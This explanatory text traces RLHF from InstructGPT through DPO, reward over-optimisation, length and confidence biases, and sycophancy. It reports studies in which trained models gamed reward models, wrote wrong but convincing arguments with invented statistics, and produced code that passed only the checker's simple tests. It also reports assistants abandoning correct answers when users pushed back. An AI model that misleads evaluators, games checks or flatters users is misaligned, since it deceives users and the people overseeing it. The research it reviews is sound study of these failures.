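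Longer summaries accounted for some of this improvement. The researchers had kept only posts with human summaries of 24 to 48 tokens to limit the effect of length, but the trained models learned to write longer ones. Correcting for length lowered their success rate by about five percentage points. The reward model also tended to score longer summaries higher. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model gave it the higher score only 62.6% of the time.

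The 6.7-billion-weight model needed about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning, and raters spent thousands of hours on the comparisons, which was a lot for the time.

### How PPO changes the policy

These text experiments, and InstructGPT after them, used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. It builds on the simple update described earlier.

Generating responses requires a lot of computation, so PPO takes several small steps on each batch of samples. After the first step, the policy differs slightly from the one that wrote the samples, and many steps on old samples could damage it. PPO therefore compares each token's current probability with its probability at the time of sampling. Once the probability has moved by a set proportion in the rewarded direction, PPO removes the incentive to move it further. In InstructGPT the limit was 20%, so if a rewarded token started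 at a probability of 10%, there was no incentive to raise it above 12%. The next batch starts from the new probabilities, so the token can still become very common over many batches.

Throughout the run, the KL penalty discourages the policy from ending up far from the reference model, whereas PPO's limit keeps the change from each batch small.

PPO also needs a better baseline than the average reward. Another network, the value function, estimates the finished response's reward from the prompt and the response so far. If the estimate rises after a token, that token gets extra credit. A PPO run therefore uses four networks (the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function), so it takes a lot of computing power and is awkward to set up.

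### InstructGPT

In early 2022, OpenAI applied the whole procedure to requests from its customers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues started with GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

The researchers hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. Candidates first took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked responses, and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers mostly chose people who agreed with them at least 75% of the time on the first two tasks and averaged 6 out of 7 on the third. Candidates also had to say for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify offensive speech.

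During training, the researchers told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, raters usually had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The evaluation instructions also asked for clear language and discouraged long, rambling answers. In borderline cases, raters had to choose the response they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help them.

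Each of the three stages used different data:

| Stage | Training prompts | What the raters supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 from raters, 1,430 from customers | An example response to each prompt |
| Reward model | 6,623 from raters, 26,584 from customers | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses to each prompt |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 31,144 from customers | Nothing |

Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since a ranking of four responses contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. But the pairs overlap. In a ranking of nine, each response appears in eight pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together and treated them as separate examples, the reward model overfitted, learning details of the training responses that didn't help with new ones. The model did much better when they processed all the pairs from one prompt together.

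Raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. In a related test, reward models correctly predicted the choices of the raters they had learned from 72.4% of the time, about as often as another rater would have agreed with them.

Raters preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-weight GPT-3. They preferred the 175-billion-weight InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen few-shot prompt, so a good prompt could make up part of the difference. Supervised fine-tuning also helped, and reinforcement learning improved the responses further. For the largest model, these two stages used less than 2% as much computation as pretraining.

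Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from collections of standard language tasks. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models nearly 80% of the time. A program can easily check the answers to most of the standard tasks, such as putting a text into a category, but 57% of the customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or ideas, for which no such check exists.

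InstructGPT also invented fewer facts than GPT-3, even though its raters had put helpfulness first. In tasks where the response should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarising a document, it made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, it gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, although the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size.

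The ratings also introduced new habits, such as hedging. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict the result accurately, then listed the factors involved and several possible outcomes. Ouyang and colleagues thought the pumpkin would probably explode. They suspected that the model hedged partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows. Raters may then have favoured hedged answers in general, and the reward model may have learned the same preference.

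Reinforcement learning made the model worse at some other things, including reading-comprehension tests, choosing sensible endings for short passages and translating French into English. Such losses are known as an alignment tax. The remedy was to mix ordinary next-token prediction on pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. This added a third term to the objective, with a weight γ:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + γ · E[log π(text)]

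The text in the last term comes from GPT-3's pretraining data. Training on it reduced the drops in score on every test without making raters like the responses less, though the model still lagged behind GPT-3 in translation and on two of the reading tests. Making the KL penalty 100 times stronger didn't fix the drops. The penalty applies only to responses to customers' prompts, which may be why it did so little to protect other skills.

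### When helpful and harmless conflict

InstructGPT usually did what users asked, even when this could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had Anthropic's crowd workers rate helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The workers talked to a model and saw two responses at each turn. For helpfulness, they asked for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest response. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. Bai and colleagues mostly let the workers decide what helpfulness and harmlessness meant.

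A reward model trained mainly on helpfulness ratings did much worse than chance at predicting harmlessness ratings, and vice versa. If a user asks for help robbing a bank, a reward model that has learned only helpfulness will tend to score a workable plan above a refusal, while one that has learned only harmlessness will tend to do the opposite. Because the two disagree systematically on such requests, each does worse on the other's ratings than random scores, which would be right half the time.

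Training on both kinds of rating mostly solved this. The combined reward model favoured helpful answers to ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones, and larger reward models handled different proportions of the two kinds of rating better. Assistants trained with the combined model were much harder to provoke than those trained for helpfulness alone, but still very helpful. In the harmlessness data, workers kept choosing the worse response, so their conversations deteriorated, and Bai and colleagues thought this was probably a poor way to teach good behaviour.

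They also found that the alignment tax depended on model size. Small models got worse at standard tests after training on human ratings, but models with 13 and 52 billion weights generally improved. Like Christiano and colleagues, they got better results by collecting fresh comparisons. About once a week, they updated the reward model and the policy, then gave the new policy to the workers to compare its responses. The workers preferred the models trained this way. Later that year, in *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic began to replace people's judgements of harmlessness with a model's.

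### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Its announcement described ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained with the same methods but different data. Trainers wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and ranked alternative replies from the model. Only about 8% of the customer prompts used for InstructGPT's reward model had been conversational.

The steps that produced ChatGPT were therefore already public. The main change for users was a free website where they could talk to the model without knowing how to write a few-shot prompt. Habits that a few dozen raters had encouraged could then affect conversations with millions of people.

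### Direct preference optimisation

PPO is complicated, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a badly trained reward model can greatly affect the policy that learns from it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a way to train on comparisons with neither PPO nor a separate reward model. DPO follows from two formulas already given.

The best policy under the KL penalty multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and divides by Z. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the next step, which is to solve this for the reward:

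r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

So any policy that solves the problem implies a reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with Z cancels. With π as the policy in training, this leaves

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log(π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)) − β log(π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)))

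Every quantity in the formula is easy to compute. Training minimises −log of this probability for the choices that raters made, which makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. In the example with β at 0.5, the best policy had raised the probability of the scattering answer from 20% to 65% and lowered that of the vague one from 80% to 35%. Putting these numbers into the formula gives a difference of 1 and a probability of 73%, the same as the reward model's scores gave.

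The original paper reports that DPO works as well as PPO-based methods or better, with hardly any tuning. It leaves open whether DPO suffers from over-optimisation, and how well a DPO policy handles unfamiliar prompts compared with one trained on an explicit reward model. In its basic form, DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so nobody rates the new responses the policy would give as it changes. The same lack of new ratings led to the endless rallies in Pong. Another problem arises when raters all agree. If every rater picks the scattering answer, the loss keeps falling as the vague answer becomes less likely, and no value of β above zero stops this.

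### Whose preferences?

About 40 people rated responses for InstructGPT, and 19 of them answered a voluntary survey. Of those 19, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. This small group is unlike the population that now uses chatbots. About 96% of the training data was in English.

The ratings also reflected the views of OpenAI's researchers, who wrote the instructions, settled difficult cases in the chat room and chose raters partly for agreeing with them. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one they judged good themselves, and hired raters because they couldn't make all the comparisons. Customers also influenced the training, because their prompts determined which requests the model practised on. For most of the project, people had to join a waiting list to use OpenAI's models,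 and the first names on it came from OpenAI employees. The raters usually didn't know where a response would appear or who would read it.

To see whether the results depended on these particular raters, Ouyang and colleagues hired others who had supplied no training data and hadn't taken the screening test. The newcomers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. They also agreed with each other slightly more often (77.3%), so the screening test hadn't produced an unusually like-minded group. In a separate test, reward models were only slightly less accurate for raters whose choices they hadn't learned from, at 69.6% compared with 72.4%. This is good evidence that InstructGPT hadn't just learned the quirks of a few individuals. But the newcomers came from the same suppliers, so it is weak evidence about everyone else. And if most people share a weakness, such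 as liking to hear that they are right, adding more raters won't remove it. (That particular weakness led to sycophancy.)

Disagreement between raters is harder to deal with. To save money, OpenAI collected only one rating for most comparisons, which made it impossible to tell whether an unusual choice was a slip or a considered minority view. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if 27% of raters prefer response B, the reward model learns to score A 1 point higher, whether those raters were careless or had a good reason.

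Reinforcement learning can then make a model give the majority's preferred answer almost every time. Suppose the reference model gives A and B equally often. With β at 1, the best policy gives A 73% of the time, which matches the share of raters who prefer it. With β at 0.1, it gives A more than 99.9% of the time, so users who would have preferred B almost never see it.

Ouyang and colleagues suggested giving more weight to raters from a minority group when a response would especially affect that group. They also proposed models that different groups could adapt to their own values, though someone would still have to decide which groups to include. Recruiting suitable raters would also be difficult, since the researchers couldn't legally hire contractors based on demographic criteria.

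## 2020 to 2024: what happens when a model is trained too hard on predicted ratings

A reward model only predicts people's ratings, and InstructGPT's reward models mispredicted more than a quarter of their raters' choices. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely, including those the reward model overrates. Early in training, most of the rise in predicted ratings reflects better responses. With enough further training, quality can stall and then fall while the predicted ratings keep rising. This over-optimisation is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

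### Why training finds the reward model's mistakes

The following numbers adapt an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026). Before reinforcement learning, a policy gives a good response 49% of the time, a fair one 49% and a bad one 2%. The true quality of these responses is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The reward model gives them rewards of 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The bad response gets the highest reward because the model overrates an irrelevant feature in it.

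The reward model ranks the two common responses correctly, and it would look accurate in a test on typical samples. Its only mistake concerns a response that raters would hardly ever have seen. The formula for the best policy under the KL penalty shows what happens as the penalty β gets weaker:

| β | Good | Fair | Bad | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
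| 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 14% | less than 0.1% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first the policy mainly replaces fair responses with good ones, and quality improves. Once few fair responses remain, the easiest way to gain more reward is to give the bad response.

Mistakes about the highest-scoring responses therefore matter most. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compared reward models that reversed the ranking of the best responses with others that reversed the ranking of the worst. When the best responses were misranked, performance looked acceptable while the policy stayed near its starting point, but collapsed as the policy moved away.

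Random error alone would be less harmful. Suppose the reward is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with an average of zero. A response with reward r then has an expected quality of

r · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the noise varies as much as the quality does, half of every gain in reward is a real improvement in quality. Choosing higher-scoring responses therefore still improves quality, but by less than the scores rise. Quality falls only if the reward model makes larger or more systematic mistakes on the responses that training favours. For example, it may have learned from short answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

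### Measuring the rise and fall

Following quality through many training runs would take a huge number of human ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model instead of human raters in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated the scores from InstructGPT's 6-billion-weight reward model as the true quality. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against each small model and checked the results with the gold model.

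They optimised against the reward model in two ways. The first was best-of-n selection, in which the policy generates n responses and the reward model selects the one with the highest score, so the policy's weights don't change. The second was reinforcement learning with PPO.

They measured how far each method had moved from the initial policy by the KL distance, the same quantity that the KL penalty limits. At a distance of 20, the new policy's responses are typically about 485 million times more likely than under the initial policy. For a response of 200 tokens, that amounts to making each token about 10% more likely. For best-of-n, the distance is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 responses.

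With d as the square root of the KL distance, the gold scores followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the initial policy. The number α sets how quickly quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

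To see the shape for reinforcement learning, take invented values of 0.5 for α and 0.2 for β, and suppose the predicted reward rises by 0.6 for each unit of d:

| KL distance | Predicted gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 4.8 | 0.67 |
| 148 | 7.3 | 0.00 |

Quality peaks at a KL distance of about 20, where log d equals α/β − 1. At a KL distance of 148, the policy is no better than when it started, but a developer who saw only the predicted reward would have no reason to stop training, because that reward has nearly tripled since the peak.

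Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so a policy could be optimised further against them before its quality fell. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. A policy with 6 billion weights gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL distance. KL distances aren't comparable between methods, because reinforcement learning moves the policy much further from its starting point for the same improvement.

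Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's judgements and found that the reinforcement learning curve also fitted DPO and related methods. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

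An imperfect reward doesn't always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model which overrates every response by the same amount still ranks them in the right order. It also cites theoretical work on best-of-n and similar methods in which quality could rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the reward model's errors relate to quality.

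### Stopping earlier, or asking again

The KL penalty was already the standard protection, but Gao and colleagues found that it helped no more than stopping the training early would have. The penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, yet at any given KL distance the gold score was the same as without it. They warned that this result might depend on their settings. Either way, developers still have to find where the gold score peaks.

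Fresh ratings address the cause more directly, because people can mark down the responses that the reward model has started to overrate. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that each new reward model follows the same curve and that the distances covered in each round add up. Splitting the training into k rounds would then add βd log k to the final quality. In the example above, four rounds would raise the true gain at a KL distance of 20 from 0.90 to about 2.1. They did not test this prediction. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a stronger model provided the fresh scores. Each update corrected the reward, but when the reward model learned only from numerical scores, over-optimisation returned within 200 training steps every time. A reward model that also learned from the stronger model's written feedback was less prone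 to over-optimisation.

Collecting more ratings at the start has limited value. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-weight reward model as the standard. They derived a limit on the achievable gain that is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL distance. Once K exceeds log M, moving further brings no benefit, so developers with few ratings should keep the policy closer to its starting point. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the largest range in the experiments, √log M grows by only about 40%. The formula fitted the results well, but for the smallest reward models a simple logarithm fitted about equally well. Aouad and colleagues also only selected or reweighted existing responses, so they haven't shown that the formula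 holds when reinforcement learning changes the policy.

These experiments all measure how far a reward model departs from the gold model, so they cannot detect mistakes that the gold model shares with the people whose choices it learned from. Researchers had to look at particular habits to find those mistakes.

### Longer answers

OpenAI's summaries had grown longer after training on ratings, and developers often treated such growth as a side effect of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-weight Llama models on each of three datasets and found that longer outputs accounted for most of the improvement in reward on two of them. The datasets were WebGPT, which contains people's choices between long answers to general questions; Stack, which uses votes on technical answers; and RLCD, which consists of conversations with automatically generated preferences.

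The researchers grouped responses by length into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards before and after training within each band. A gain within a band therefore couldn't be due to much longer answers.

| Dataset | Average length before | Average length after | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 tokens | 230 tokens | 2% |
| Stack | 203 tokens | 257 tokens | 53% |
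| RLCD | 59 tokens | 94 tokens | 27% |

The Stack responses were already close to the maximum length, which may explain why length mattered less there.

Then Singhal and colleagues discarded the reward model and rewarded responses only for being close to a longer target length. Language models acting as raters preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% after ordinary training. On RLCD the figures were 64% and 63%. Any preference these raters had for length can't fully explain the results. Picking the longest of eight responses from the original WebGPT model gave even longer answers than training on length did, but the raters preferred those only 48% of the time. Training for length with a KL penalty had apparently made the answers more descriptive as well as longer.

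The remedies all had drawbacks. Tripling the KL penalty cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 120, but the raters preferred the shorter answers to the ordinary trained model's only 45% of the time. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward made training fail on two of the three datasets. The researchers also balanced the training comparisons so that longer responses won no more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT, this lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the rewards remained almost as strongly correlated with length as before.

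By 2026, some reward models were biased against long answers rather than towards them. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem came with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a wordier version of the correct answer (about 480 words). The oldest model was much better at choosing the correct answer when that answer was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, did worse when the correct answer was wordy, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

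Fein and colleagues reduced the bias in both directions without retraining. They identified the pattern of internal activity that distinguished wordy answers from concise ones, and removed it before the reward model calculated its score. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when a reward model relies on several misleading features, correcting for one can push the policy towards the others. It also cites a study in which two methods of correcting for length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters wanted a longer response.

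### Overstated confidence

InstructGPT often hedged, perhaps because OpenAI had told its raters to reward humility. By contrast, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that models trained with RLHF tend to express too much confidence in their answers. It traces this to reward models that gave higher scores when stated confidence was high, regardless of the quality of the response. Differences in rater instructions and training data may explain why InstructGPT differed, although nobody has tested the two cases side by side.

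The paper proposes two remedies. One adds explicit confidence scores to the reward model's training examples, so that it learns to connect confidence with quality. The other adjusts each reward based on how it compares with a running average of past rewards. Both brought the models' stated confidence closer to their actual accuracy, and performance was otherwise similar to that of ordinary PPO.

The bias was still present in 2026. Fein and colleagues added the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers. A good reward model would prefer a plain correct answer to a hedged correct one, but a hedged wrong answer to a plain wrong one. All five reward models they tested preferred the plain wrong answer. Hedging a correct answer also reduced their accuracy by an average of 22.6%, because they often chose a confident wrong answer instead. Removing the pattern of activity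 linked to hedging helped all five. A related correction, for answers labelled with low, medium or high confidence, had mixed results at full strength. It doubled the link between confidence and correctness in one reward model but more than halved it in another that had been better to begin with.

Using several reward models is another common remedy. If each makes different mistakes, a response that one overrates will probably get a lower score from the others, so developers can use the average score or, more cautiously, the lowest. Aouad and colleagues cite work by Coste and others (2024) and Eisenstein and others (2023) in which such combinations reduced over-optimisation but, according to the latter paper's title, did not eliminate it. Combining models can't correct a mistake they all share. The lowest score from the five reward models in the 2026 tests would still usually be higher for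 a confident wrong answer than for a hedged one.

### Less variety between answers

Training on ratings also makes a model's answers to the same prompt more alike. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained with RLHF handled unfamiliar prompts better than models that had only had supervised fine-tuning, but gave less varied responses.

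Some loss of variety is intended, since a chatbot shouldn't keep giving vague answers just for variety. But the same process removes good alternatives. Suppose a model gives two equally good explanations of why the sky is blue equally often, and the reward model happens to score one of them 0.1 higher. With the KL penalty β at 0.02, the best policy gives that explanation more than 99% of the time. This is the correct solution to the problem the developers set, so better training algorithms won't prevent it. GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in the title of their paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (mode collapse means settling on one or a few kinds of output).

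A stronger penalty preserves more variety but also more poor responses. Users can ask for a different kind of answer, but this works only if the model still responds to such requests. The subtitle of *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) refers to both a collapse in what models write by default and a loss of the ability to steer them with prompts.

### Wrong answers that persuade more people

The reward models in the gold-model experiments made mistakes that the gold model could detect. More troublingly, a policy could learn to fool the people giving the ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

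For the questions, the researchers tried a general reward model trained on users' choices between chatbots, and a specialised one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, they imitated a hurried human checker by giving a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two simplest tests. They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program, and paid them more for correct judgements. The readers had three minutes per answer and the students had ten minutes per program. Neither group knew whether a response came from before or after reinforcement learning.

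| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong responses accepted before | Wrong responses accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. When the trained model answered questions wrongly, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence, including statistics, was more convincing. Its programs were harder to read and had fewer of the obvious errors people look for. One of its wrong programs passed every test its human checker wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem failed the checker's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

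These results attracted attention because the researchers hadn't set out to train a misleading model. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the question-answering setup had made it almost impossible for the model to succeed honestly. During training, the program cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models didn't see the passage at all. Under these conditions, a policy can learn to sound convincing but not to answer correctly. When the critics reran the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter (A or B) about 98% of the time.

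They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, a newer Llama model and reasoning before the answer, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the full passage accounted for most of the improvement. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they had deliberately withheld information because human judges often work with limited information too.

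The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces this behaviour, but some of the original evidence stands. The critics reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study, so they haven't shown whether people would still accept more wrong answers from the corrected model. On the programming task, the program cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but this is less severe than a missing passage. Wen and colleagues also found that a model trained on actual correctness improved at the task and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the behaviour. The safest conclusion is that a policy will learn to persuade when neither it nor its reward model has the information needed to determine what is true. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept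 that training on people's approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in chatbots trained on user feedback.

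## 2022 to 2026: how ratings came to reward agreement with the user

Raters approve some wrong answers because they can't check them, and others because the answers match what people already believe. A chatbot trained on such approval can become sycophantic, meaning it agrees with or flatters the user when accuracy or sound judgement calls for something else. It may confirm a false belief, such as that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising. It may also drop a right answer as soon as the user objects, or praise a clumsy poem because the user wrote it.

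Agreeing with users can be reasonable, because they are often right and even a mistaken objection is some evidence that an answer needs checking. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites work by Atwell and others (2025), who compared models with an ideal reasoner that treats the user's opinion as one more piece of evidence. The models moved further towards the user's belief than the evidence justified.

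### Tests on five early assistants

In 2022, Perez and others gave multiple-choice questions to models trained with RLHF to be helpful. The users in the prompts described their views, on politics or philosophy for example, and the models tended to choose answers that matched those views. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested whether this also happened with ordinary requests to released products. They used Claude 1.3 and Claude 2 from Anthropic, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, and Meta's Llama 2.

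The researchers first asked chatbots for comments on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems. Comments on the same argument became more positive if the user added "I really like the argument" and more negative if the user claimed to dislike it.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" (2023) challenged assistants' answers to factual and mathematical questions with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020, but apologised and changed its answer to India when challenged. Assistants gave in even on questions where they had separately expressed high confidence. When users suggested a wrong answer before the assistant replied, but said they were really not sure, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with Llama 2 affected most and GPT-4 least.

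These failures could partly reflect uncertainty about the facts, so another test used 15 famous poems that every assistant could attribute correctly. Users asked for an analysis of a poem but named the wrong poet, for instance attributing John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath. The assistants often repeated the wrong name without correcting it.

### What the raters had preferred

All five assistants had learned from human ratings, so Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause in those ratings. They took 15,000 pairs of responses that Anthropic's crowd workers had compared for helpfulness, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's views. A statistical model using only these features correctly predicted the raters' choices in 71.3% of new comparisons, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion weights.

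Other things being equal, raters were more likely to choose a response that matched the user's beliefs. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors of raters' choices, though no single feature changed the chance of a response being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful responses, so the ratings rewarded both agreement and truthfulness, which conflict only when the user is wrong.

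The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and wrote different replies to a user who believed each one. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake did much better, but on the hardest misconceptions the reward model still scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They weren't the people who held the false beliefs, and they had no internet access, so some who chose the agreeing reply were probably just persuaded by it.

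Later work suggests that the preference for agreement is real but small. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study by Meta researchers from October, note that Cheng and others found slightly more flattery in preferred responses than in rejected ones across four datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues then examined three collections themselves. HH-RLHF contains the choices of Anthropic's crowd workers, Chatbot Arena contains votes by members of the public on a website that compares models, and Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries. A language model scored how far each response agreed with the user's claims and also judged whether those claims were valid. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred response agreed more than the other, minus the percentage in which it agreed less:

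| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or personal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or personal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Most of the preference for agreement in HH-RLHF is not worrying, because the raters often chose agreement when the user was right. Chatbot Arena is more worrying, because its voters favoured agreement most strongly on invalid moral or personal claims. Raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred disagreement on such claims, so the taste for flattery varies between groups of raters.

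Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model may learn to associate agreement in general with reward if the dataset contains many valid claims, which it is right to agree with. The reward model has no separate way to check what is true, and "agree with the user" is an easier rule to learn than "agree with the user when the user is right".

### When training increases agreement

A slight preference among raters could change the chatbot slightly or a lot. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what determines the size and direction of the change. They started from the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty, which multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β).

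Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let A be 1 if a response agrees with it and 0 if the response corrects it. Then

agreement after − agreement before = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z

Cov is the covariance over the responses of the model before reinforcement learning, and Z is the average of exp(r/β) over all these responses. Because Z is always positive, training makes agreement more common exactly when the covariance is positive, which happens when agreeing responses have a higher average exp(r/β) than correcting ones.

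Because A is either 0 or 1, the covariance has a simple form:

Cov(A, exp(r/β)) = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)

Here p is the share of agreeing responses before training, and m₁ and m₀ are the average values of exp(r/β) for agreeing and correcting responses.

Suppose that a model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, and that the reward model gives every agreeing response 1 point more than every correcting one. Set the rewards to 1 and 0. With β at 1, m₁ is 2.72 and m₀ is 1, so the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.72, or 0.36. Z is 1.52. Dividing gives 0.24, and the rate of agreement rises from 30% to 54%. A weaker penalty raises it further:

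| β | Agreement after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 76% |
| 0.2 | 98% |

(Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this quantity, so a larger β in their paper means stronger optimisation.)

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the model is undecided. If the model had agreed with the claim 1% of the time, training with β at 1 would have raised this to only 2.7%. A reward for agreement therefore does less harm to answers the model gives confidently regardless of the user's view.

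Selecting the highest-scoring of several responses has much the same effect. If 70% of a model's responses correct the user and the rest agree, all four responses in a sample of four will be corrections 24% of the time (0.7⁴). If agreeing responses always score higher, users would therefore see agreement 76% of the time.

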